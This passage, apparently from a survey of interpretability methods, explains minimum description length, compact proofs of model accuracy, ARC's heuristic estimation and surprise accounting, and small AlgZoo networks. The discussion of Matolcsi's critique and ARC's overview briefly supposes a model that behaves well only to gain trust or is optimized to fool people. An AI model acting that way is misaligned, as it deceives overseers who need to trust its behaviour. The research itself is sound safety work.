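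The other reply is *refined* MDL, which assigns one code to a whole family of hypotheses and adds more bits the more datasets the family could fit. This removes the arbitrary choice of how to write down each hypothesis. However, *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017) notes that refined MDL can be computed efficiently for only a few families.

Researchers can choose the precision by experiment, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did, and check whether the ranking changes under other sensible codes. A large difference that survives these checks is good evidence that one explanation is more economical, but a difference of 16 bits in 900 is too small to show this.

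### Readability and danger

A short description may be impossible to read. A compressed text file, for example, is shorter than the original but gibberish to a human reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which uses MDL as a foundation for interpretability, acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, *independent additivity*, which means that each feature can be understood separately and that understanding them all together requires nothing more. This rules out codes in which the meaning of one feature depends on all the others. The requirement doesn't guarantee that any single feature makes sense to a person, and the bit count leaves out the words needed to describe the feature. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the length of an SAE's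 code to measure only conciseness, one of several explanatory virtues in its framework.

Bushnaq and colleagues make a related argument about weights, that a short list of the weights in use isn't necessarily a short account of the computation. The parts can interact in complicated ways when they pass through the neurons. The researchers regard low rank as a stand-in for simplicity, which they say the field still has no principled way to measure.

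For safety, the bigger problem is that description length counts all bits equally, whatever they describe. Suppose a feature marks requests for help with a bioweapon and is active on one token in 10 million. Adding its direction to the dictionary takes 6,144 bits. If the feature saves a net 100 bits each time it is active, it makes the total description shorter only after about 620 million tokens, so the shortest description of a smaller text leaves it out. A feature for a common formatting quirk, active on one token in 100, would need only about 6,200 tokens if it saved the same number of bits each time.

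One can instead measure errors by their effect on the model's output, so that the code doesn't use bits on details that later layers ignore. But the bioweapon feature would still count for little on average. Giving dangerous errors more weight has the same limitation as Deshpande's protected features, because someone has to identify them in advance.

Failing to compress the residual also does not prove that it is noise. As Grünwald explains, "noise" in MDL means the bits left over under the hypotheses one has considered, and a different kind of hypothesis might compress them. A code based on how often each digit occurs cannot compress the digits of pi, yet a short program can generate them. Similarly, an SAE's error could come from a simple computation that sparse features describe badly, even if no larger SAE can capture it.

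## Compact proofs: understanding measured by proof length and tightness

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed evaluating an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network has at least a certain accuracy. They measure the length of the proof and how close the proven accuracy is to the true one. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound, or both. Unlike a short description of the network, the proof guarantees something about how the network will behave. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that the method tests explanations researchers have already found by other means.

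### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were correct on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 41, 7, the head therefore gives roughly three quarters of its attention to 41, most of the rest to 40, and almost none to the others.

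To turn this into a proof, the researchers first argue that a certain calculation can never overstate the accuracy of any model with this architecture. They then run the calculation on the actual weights. The record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. If the explanation is wrong, the calculation gives a lower figure, but the model's accuracy is still at least that high.

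They tried 102 ways of doing this. The simplest is brute force, which runs the model on every input and requires no understanding. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Gross described it as completely faithful but useless for many applications. It resembles the causal scrubbing hypothesis that everything matters, which always scores 100%, except that here the length of the proof counts against it.

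A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. Suppose the sequence is 5, 12, 41, 3. If the model answers correctly when the 12 becomes another 5, when the 5 becomes another 12, and on a few similar variants, it must also answer correctly on the original. The proof therefore only has to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number, in whatever order is worst for the model. Gross and colleagues call this proof *cubic* because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

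The *sub-cubic* proofs also use the claim that the head attends more to larger numbers. If every other number is well below the largest, the head attends little to them, so the researchers can assume the worst case for what it copies from them instead of checking each one separately. If another number is too close to the largest, they count the model's answer as wrong.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proven | Unexplained dimensions |
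|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. But those points correspond to about 790,000 sequences, whereas the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Someone relying on the proof has to allow for the model failing on all 790,000.

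Compact proofs save more computation when the input is longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Counting what the proof must look up

The last column of the table shows the *unexplained dimensionality* of each proof, which is the number of values needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, given the structure that the proof relies on. Brute force treats the whole model as an unknown function that gives 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, so it leaves 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values unexplained. The cubic proof needs only five tables computed from the weights. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴.

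Unexplained dimensionality has the advantage of treating any unexplained part, whatever its size, as something one has to check by enumeration. But even the sub-cubic proof leaves roughly as many values unexplained as the model has weights (about 8,300). The measure also counts every value equally, including those that hardly affect the answer.

Proofs that use more understanding tend to be shorter but give weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to lossy compression, since a more compressed account of a model usually leaves out more details. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Length and tightness therefore have to be judged together. A bound of 70% is poor for a brute-force proof but may reflect real understanding in a much shorter one.

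### Assuming the worst about the residual

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation". They obtain a *worst-case bound* by replacing the unexplained parts with the values that would most reduce the model's performance, rather than with averages or activations from another input.

Suppose the explained part of a model puts the correct answer 5 logits ahead, and two unexplained parts can each change this lead by up to 3 in either direction. If their effects average zero, mean ablation leaves the lead at 5. Resample ablation gives leads between −1 and 11, most of them positive. A worst-case bound has to use −1 and count the answer as wrong, even if the two parts never both lower the lead by 3 on the same input.

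Errors that cancelled on average let false hypotheses pass causal scrubbing, but such errors cannot push a proven bound above the true accuracy. The drawback is that the proof also leaves out genuine cancellation unless someone has explained it.

For example, suppose one part of a model adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The total effect is always zero, but adding the separate worst cases gives −10, because the first part's worst case is 0 (at $y = 0$) and the second's is −10 (at $y = 10$). The researchers partly avoid this by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the average accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

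### How small errors compound

The attention scores show how quickly such losses can grow. Before the model converts them into shares of attention, the scores form a 64 × 64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. If the last number made no difference, all the rows would be identical and the table would have rank one. The real table is very close to rank one. In the model the researchers studied in most detail, the table's largest singular value, which measures the strength of its main pattern, was about 7,440, and the next largest was under 15.

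The table is the product of four smaller matrices. Multiplying them in full takes too many operations for the shortest proofs, so the researchers separate out the strongest patterns in each matrix, multiply those exactly, and bound the product of the remainders.

The true effect of these leftovers is tiny. They change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85, while increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7. Here are four ways to calculate or bound that effect:

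| Method | Largest possible change | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the answer | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and use the largest singular value of the result | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. Multiplying the largest singular values of four matrices allows for the worst case, where each matrix sends its output exactly in the direction the next one stretches most. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is quicker to compute but gives an even looser bound. A change equivalent to 390 would let a 0 receive more attention than a 63, so it leaves no guarantee.

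A better method brought the bound down to 5.67 without multiplying all four matrices together, and proofs of this kind guaranteed an average accuracy of 67.5%. A version that needs even less computation, because it handles one matrix at a time, gave a bound of 97, and the guaranteed accuracy fell to 31.6%.

The leftovers look like noise, and nobody has a short argument for why they don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no such argument exists. This could make the method unusable for deep networks. If the bound for each layer were ten times too large and these factors multiplied, the bound after six layers would be a million times too large.

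### Modular addition and group operations

The first follow-ups applied the method to networks with neurons. Earlier researchers had found that some small transformers use sines and cosines to add two numbers modulo 59, but they treated the MLP as a black box. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that each neuron in the MLP computes the area of a rectangle under a curve, so together they approximate an integral.

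The actual error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%, but the bounds that Yip and colleagues could prove in time proportional to the number of parameters were between 48% and 70%. Their calculation assumes the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and ignores that too many rectangles in one place can make up for too few next to it. An error bound below 100% shows that the explanation has some content, but not that it accounts for the MLP's precision.

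Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Their proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculate how far ahead it puts the correct answer. Because the idealized network is symmetrical, a single run is enough.
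2. For each input, put a bound on how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealized ones.
3. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected those failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked some of the neurons it requires.

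That result supports compact proofs as a measure of completeness, because the failures led the researchers to networks they did not understand. But a failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation. An earlier account of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0% every time, even though it describes real regularities in the weights. Translating an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, and a more skilful translation might have given a better bound. Wu and colleagues therefore see proofs as a complement to interventions. When they repeated the interventions that had seemed to support the earlier account, they got similar results on a network for which the account couldn't be true.

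### Guarantees for circuits and sparse autoencoders

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) have since applied worst-case reasoning to circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They searched for circuits in small image classifiers and used verification software to check that each circuit's output stayed close to the full network's. One check covered every image within a small distance of the test images, and another covered every set of activations that such images could produce outside the circuit.

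Circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation passed the second check only 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset and the method. Circuits found with the verifier were of similar size and always passed, by construction. This supports Miller and colleagues' finding that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the ablation. But verification was slow. On one set of photographs, finding a circuit took about 90 minutes with the verifier and a fraction of a second without it. Like earlier circuit tests, the verifier doesn't check what the components compute.

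Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a modified model the size of GPT-2. He removed the model's normalization steps, replaced some attention heads with short programs, and retrained their outputs. The resulting circuit has three connections and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It was correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit that matched exactly kept all 144 attention heads. Somani limits the guarantee to the rebuilt model and the listed prompts.

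In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the worst-case error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in reconstructing GPT-2's activations when words are replaced with synonyms. Both the bounds and the errors found by a deliberate search were much larger in later layers, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. Retraining the layer 6 SAE using the verifier during training cut its bound by about 90%.

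Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to small changes, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. The verifiers can't yet follow a range of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a new range of activations at each layer. This keeps errors from compounding between layers, but it gives a separate guarantee for each layer rather than one for the whole model.

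### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what the unexplained parts would typically do instead of assuming the worst case. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work. ARC proposes presuming that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them, and then revising the estimate.

Suppose 100 unexplained errors are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the worst case they add up to 100. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 10. If someone then shows that 50 of them always have the same sign, the standard deviation rises to about 50. An estimate only has to include the known connections between errors, while a proof would also have to rule out all the others.

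The four leftover matrices from the attention scores show how much this can help. Their Frobenius norms multiply to about 1,932. If their entries were independent random numbers, the norm of the product would typically be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$ for each of the three multiplications, because the matrices meet in 32 dimensions:

$$\frac{1932}{32^{3/2}} \approx 10.7.$$

The true value is about 12. Presuming independence gives an estimate within about 11% of it, while the worst-case bound is 160 times too large.

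Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the same principle to a whole model, a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers. He used the weights to estimate the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer, without running it on any inputs. ARC now calls this a *mechanistic estimate*.

The estimator follows the distribution of each important quantity through the model, storing each distribution as ten equally likely values. It calculates the distributions of the attention scores almost exactly. It then treats the scores at different positions as independent of each other, and the amount of attention a number receives as independent of the effect of copying that number. Finally, it combines these distributions to estimate the output probabilities.

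The estimate of 0.99992 was close to the true figure of 0.99990, but simply guessing 1 would also have been close, off by only 0.0001. In his other, harder test, Gabriel Wu made 100 damaged copies of the model by adding random noise to every weight, and the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. He was somewhat satisfied with this result, and noted that he hadn't tuned the estimator based on its performance.

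ARC uses the number of bits of surprise to judge whether an explanation is complete. He had not yet counted the bits in the calculation, but he strongly suspected that the total exceeded the budget, which he put at roughly the number of the model's parameters, about 8,500. A useful estimate would also have to compete with running the model on a random sample of inputs.

Even the small error on the undamaged model shows that an estimate lacks a proof's guarantee. A proven lower bound can't exceed the true accuracy, but an estimate can, with no guaranteed limit on how far. Including one more connection can also make the estimate worse if another connection with the opposite effect is left out.

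The loss matters most when parts of a network work together in a way nobody has noticed. Suppose a harmful output requires two internal conditions, each of which holds on one input in 1,000. An estimate that presumes independence gives a probability of one in a million. If the network always produces the two conditions together, the true probability is one in 1,000. A worst-case bound allows for this possibility, but the estimate stays a thousand times too low until someone finds the connection.

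## Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

An estimate that presumes independence stays wrong until someone finds the connections it leaves out, so it would help to know when to stop looking for them. In June 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC proposed a score for this purpose, which he called *surprise accounting*:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

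Both terms are in bits. The first term covers coincidences within the explanation. It grows by one bit each time the explanation relies on a detail of the network that could just as easily have been different. The second term is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour given the explanation.

Without the first term, one could explain away any behaviour by looking through enough patterns. In a discussion of mathematical coincidences, Hilton points out that if each of the 1,024 possible 10-bit statements has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason.

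ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Unlike proof length and tightness, both terms are measured in bits, so they can be added. The total also resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that combines how poorly a model fits the data with a penalty for its parameters.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The inputs feed two trees of seven AND and OR gates each, one in the top half of the circuit and one in the bottom half. A final gate combines the two results, and some of the connections have NOT gates on them. The circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs, even though the arrangement of gates looks random.

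| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so getting TRUE every time is as surprising as tossing 256 heads in a row.

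An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. It costs one bit to notice that the final gate is an OR and not an AND, and each TRUE then carries only $\log_2(4/3)$ bits of surprise:

$$1 + 256\log_2(4/3) \approx 107.25.$$

This explanation makes the behaviour less surprising but doesn't prove that the output is always TRUE.

The next step is to compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both connections have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two inputs to the final gate, so this pattern has a surprise of 15 bits.

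Matching connections therefore start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. If they lead into an AND in one half and an OR in the other, the outputs are opposite too. If both gates are the same kind, the outputs agree half the time and the correlation disappears. These cases are equally likely as far as anyone has noticed yet, so the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219, and the total becomes

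$$16 + 256\log_2(1/0.78125) \approx 107.17.$$

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating this adds seven bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. Since one half must be TRUE, the explanation now proves that the final OR is always TRUE, and no surprise remains.

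Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves barely more than that. The pattern of AND and OR gates saves nothing without the NOT pattern, so adding it alone would raise the total to 114.25 bits. Together, the two patterns save 84 bits. A search that accepted only improvements would have found both, but only because the NOT pattern alone lowers the total slightly, by less than a tenth of a bit. ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks by gradient descent, which also works by small improvements, so it could miss patterns that lower the total only in combination.

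### When to stop looking

Hilton's stopping rule is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. He could apply the rule here because he had built the circuit. He chose the top half at random, made the bottom half by negating a copy of it using De Morgan's laws, and joined the halves with an OR. About one in 8.4 million random circuits with the same layout would meet all 23 conditions.

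He allowed for the possibility that his construction was redundant, and in fact it was. De Morgan's laws also make it possible to move every NOT gate back to the inputs, switching some ANDs and ORs along the way. Three facts then guarantee that the output is TRUE:

- The final gate is an OR, which costs 1 bit.
- Each of the eight inputs enters one half unchanged and the other half reversed, which costs 8 bits.
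- No pair of matching gates consists of two ANDs. Three of the four possible combinations satisfy this, so it costs 0.415 bits per pair, or 2.9 bits in total.

The second fact means that at least one of any two matching connections is TRUE at the start. This still holds after each pair of gates unless both gates are ANDs. The total is about 11.9 bits, roughly half of Hilton's figure. He made the two halves exact opposites, which is more than the behaviour required. When the total matches the optimization applied, the explanation covers what the builder put in, but a shorter explanation may still exist.

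Other behaviour has no short explanation. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that the output looks random. If the circuit computed such a function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

A lookup table can be a good explanation for the same reason. Suppose a network has memorized the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table takes 1,000 bits, and if no rule connects the answers, no shorter explanation can give them all. If the network instead answers whether each number from 1 to 1,000 is even, an explanation of how it checks the last digit should take far fewer bits than the table.

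### How it differs from description length

Surprise accounting has the same form as the two-part code used in minimum description length. When a reader asked about the difference, Hilton replied that description length is a way to choose a model for some data. The data here would be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. The best model would ignore its input and always output TRUE, or compute "$x_1$ OR NOT $x_1$" if it had to use gates. Either model would describe the outputs perfectly but be unrelated to this circuit. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given and the aim is to explain why it behaves as it does.

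A full description of the circuit doesn't answer that question either. Given the layout, the description takes 45 bits, one for each of the 15 AND or OR gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT gate might be. Hilton's explanation takes only 23 bits because the other 22 choices make no difference to the output.

### Surprising compared with what?

The main objection to surprise accounting is that the number of bits depends on the *reference class*, the set of circuits one considers possible. Noticing that a gate is an OR takes one bit only if AND and OR are the only options and equally likely. With four equally likely kinds of gate, each of the eight observations about AND and OR gates would take two bits, and the total would be 31. One could also count the bits needed to specify which gate is meant, almost four for one gate out of 15. Hilton agreed that the choice of reference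 class was somewhat arbitrary and that this was an obstacle to formalizing the method. ARC was preparing a paper on the subject, but he said that the core issue remained unresolved.

The example also mixes two reference classes. The 256 bits come from treating the outputs as random, and the 23 bits come from treating the gates as random. But random gates don't produce random outputs. About one in 20 circuits with this layout always outputs TRUE. This happens, for example, when the same input reaches the final OR through ORs alone, unchanged in one half of the circuit and negated in the other.

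Compared with random circuits, then, the behaviour carries only about 4.3 bits of surprise before anyone explains it. The explanation "This is one of the circuits that always output TRUE" would also take about 4.3 bits to state and leave no surprise, though it explains nothing. Another rule must exclude such explanations. One candidate is to penalise computation, which is how *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes surprise accounting.

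### Attempts at a formal definition

That paper is part of ARC's attempt to design a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) contrasts this with a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a proof.

One of the paper's examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before any digits are known, the best guess is 4.5 per digit, or 90 in total. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and learning all 20 digits gives the true sum of 78. Christiano and colleagues argue that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, so if it predicts that the next digit will lower its guess, the guess should already be lower.

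They could not turn this principle into a satisfactory definition. One version requires the estimator to predict its own later guesses, but an estimator could pass by treating such questions as a special case. Another requires the errors to average zero over some distribution of problems. Even in a simple setting, the most straightforward way of combining two estimates under this rule is #P-hard, so it probably can't be done efficiently. The rule also runs into the reference-class problem again, because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary.

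Cherry-picked arguments are also a problem. The first four digits are 5, 4, 1 and 9, and revealing only the 5 and the 9 raises the guess to 95, which is further from the truth. Surprise accounting would not prevent this mistake, but it would help in searching for better arguments because it favours short explanations over long lists of results.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Surprise accounting is useful only if surprising behaviour has an explanation. ARC believes it does, based on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about *reversible* circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

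Consider a reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. For a circuit with $3n$ bits, the probability that none does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

or roughly $10^{-445}$ for $n=10$. The conjecture is that some efficient program can check explanations of this coincidence. The program receives a circuit and a text, which must be reasonably short compared with the circuit. For every circuit with the property, there must be a text that the program accepts. For 99% of random circuits, there must be none.

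ARC first considered circuits that always output TRUE, like Hilton's. It abandoned that version because many random circuits compute a constant anyway, and because a program could do well without any explanation by testing a few random inputs. It also tried a version about counting triangles in networks of points and lines. That version was true, but for an uninteresting reason, according to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

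Requiring 100% instead of 99% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false. The 99% version is easier to satisfy because the program can sometimes be wrong and only has to recognize structure that might cause the coincidence. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

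Many theoretical computer scientists think that even the 99% version is false. ARC said that a refutation might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. A proof would not fully settle the matter, because the text the program accepts need not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of this conjecture for neural networks with random weights. The coincidence is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all $n$ outputs negative. They show that very wide networks can behave almost like random functions with some activation functions, such as tanh, but not with others, such as ReLU.

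As stated, the property isn't rare enough. Each input has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of making all the outputs negative, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property. No program could accept a text for all of those networks while accepting one for only 1% of networks overall. Using half as many outputs would fix this. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their own conjecture is true. They write that if ARC's original conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that one should then expect to find them inside AI models.

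### Finding the explanation

Even if explanations exist, they may be too hard to find. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, made this the main point of a critique he published that year. ARC planned to search for an explanation while training the model, using some measure of the explanation's quality and a limited amount of compute.

Matolcsi worried mainly that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation within the model. GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training text, and the search for explanations should accept this as a brute fact. But it must not accept "the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to" in the same way, because the model might be behaving well only to gain people's trust. Under surprise accounting, a brute fact is acceptable if no explanation has lower total surprise, but a limited search can't establish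 that.

The search could also explain too much. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. Deriving both facts from gravity would usually count as a better explanation. But if the model has learned nothing about gravity, the search could use up its compute deriving physics before it reached anything relevant to safety.

ARC argued earlier, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, that finding explanations becomes a well-defined search problem once we define an explanation. It conjectured that the search would take no more compute than finding and running the model. In the discussion of Matolcsi's critique, a defender added that training already determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from general rules, so a search for explanations might learn to divide them the same way.

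The objection to this is that during training, a model only has to learn what improves its performance. A search for explanations would also have to uncover a hidden plan that neither improves performance nor makes the model simpler. The objection is strong, and ARC has not yet shown how a measure could reward finding such a plan without also rewarding a search for many irrelevant details.

An ARC researcher conceded that any realistic safety application would have to deal with brute facts from training data, and thought ARC should work on this alongside the formal theory. ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, suggests learning about the outside world from samples but analysing the model through its weights, because the model, unlike the world, may have been optimized during training to fool people. The overview says that ARC has spent little time on the details and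 does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a model and using it to improve an estimate.

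## Surprise accounting on networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Hilton knew how many bits of optimization had gone into his circuit because he had built it himself. That number is harder to find for a trained network. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, as test cases for complete explanations. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but has not succeeded.

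ARC counts a network as fully understood if a mechanistic estimate of its performance has a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimization that selected the network. Keeping the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, applies 10 bits of optimization. Gradient descent doesn't choose from a list like this, so ARC uses an upper bound, the number of bits needed to store the weights. At 32 bits per weight, 432 weights take 13,824 bits. An explanation with more surprise than this is certainly incomplete, but one with less could still exceed the true number of bits of optimization.

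ARC trained the three networks discussed here to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a list $h$ of hidden neurons using the same weights at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\right).$$

After the last number, a third matrix turns $h$ into a logit for each position, and the position with the highest logit is the answer. A network with $d$ neurons that reads $n$ numbers has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

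### Ten parameters

The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. It has to pick the second-largest, which here is the smaller of the two, and it picks the wrong one about once in 13,000 tries.

Let $\Delta$ be the logit for $x_1$ minus the logit for $x_0$, so $\Delta$ should be positive when $x_1$ is smaller. The network has no constant terms, so $\Delta$ is a linear function of the two numbers within each region where the same neurons stay on, and these regions are wedges that meet at the origin.

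ARC first rescales the neurons, without changing the outputs, so that the input weights are +1 and −1. After the first number, one neuron holds $x_0$ if it is positive, and the other holds $-x_0$ if $x_0$ is negative. After the second number, either neuron may be on alone, or both may be on. With two possible signs for $x_0$, this makes six wedges. In each one,

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge.

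The correct answer changes along the line $x_0 = x_1$, which runs through the two wedges where both neurons are on. In the other four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In one of them, for instance, $x_0$ is positive and $x_1$ is larger than $x_0$, so $\Delta$ must be negative if $a_1$ is larger than $a_0$. In the two wedges the line crosses, the coefficients must be nearly equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$).

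The error rate follows from this small mismatch. The network's answer changes along a line with slope $a_0/a_1$ instead of 1. Near 45 degrees, a difference of 1/2,048 in slope is an angle of 1/4,096 radians, so the two wedges together contain 1/2,048 radians of wrong answers. All directions are equally likely for two independent normal numbers, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians, so the error rate is

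$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating it equally well by running the network would take tens of thousands of random inputs.

ARC counts the surprise of the explanation as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
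| Which coefficient is larger in 4 of the wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients are nearly equal in the other 2 wedges (11 bits each) | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The rescaling adds no surprise because it works whatever the sizes of the weights. Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, since the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, though it has not measured the bits of optimization directly.

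The count can be slightly lower, about 36 bits, because the comparisons in all four wedges follow from earlier checks. For example, when only the first neuron is on and $x_0$ is positive, $a_0/a_1$ equals the size of that neuron's weight on itself, which an earlier check showed to be less than 1.

The analysis also shows that the network is always right if all four weights in $W^{hh}$ have an absolute value of exactly 1 and the output weights are suitable. One neuron then ends up holding the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_0$, and the other holds the amount by which $x_0$ exceeds $x_1$.

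ARC describes its method as fairly brute force, since it checks the wedges one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, and a recurrent network takes another step for each additional number. In the 432-parameter network, using even one bit for each of 14,000 regions would exceed the upper bound of 13,824 bits.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC considers even this network too deep to explain adequately by brute force alone, so the explanation uses approximate symmetries in the weights.

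Suppose 12 regions form six pairs, and the network behaves almost identically on the two regions in each pair. An explanation can then establish the symmetry once and check six regions instead of 12, which saves computation and bits. But because the symmetry is only approximate, the explanation must either use more bits to describe the differences or leave them as errors in the estimate.

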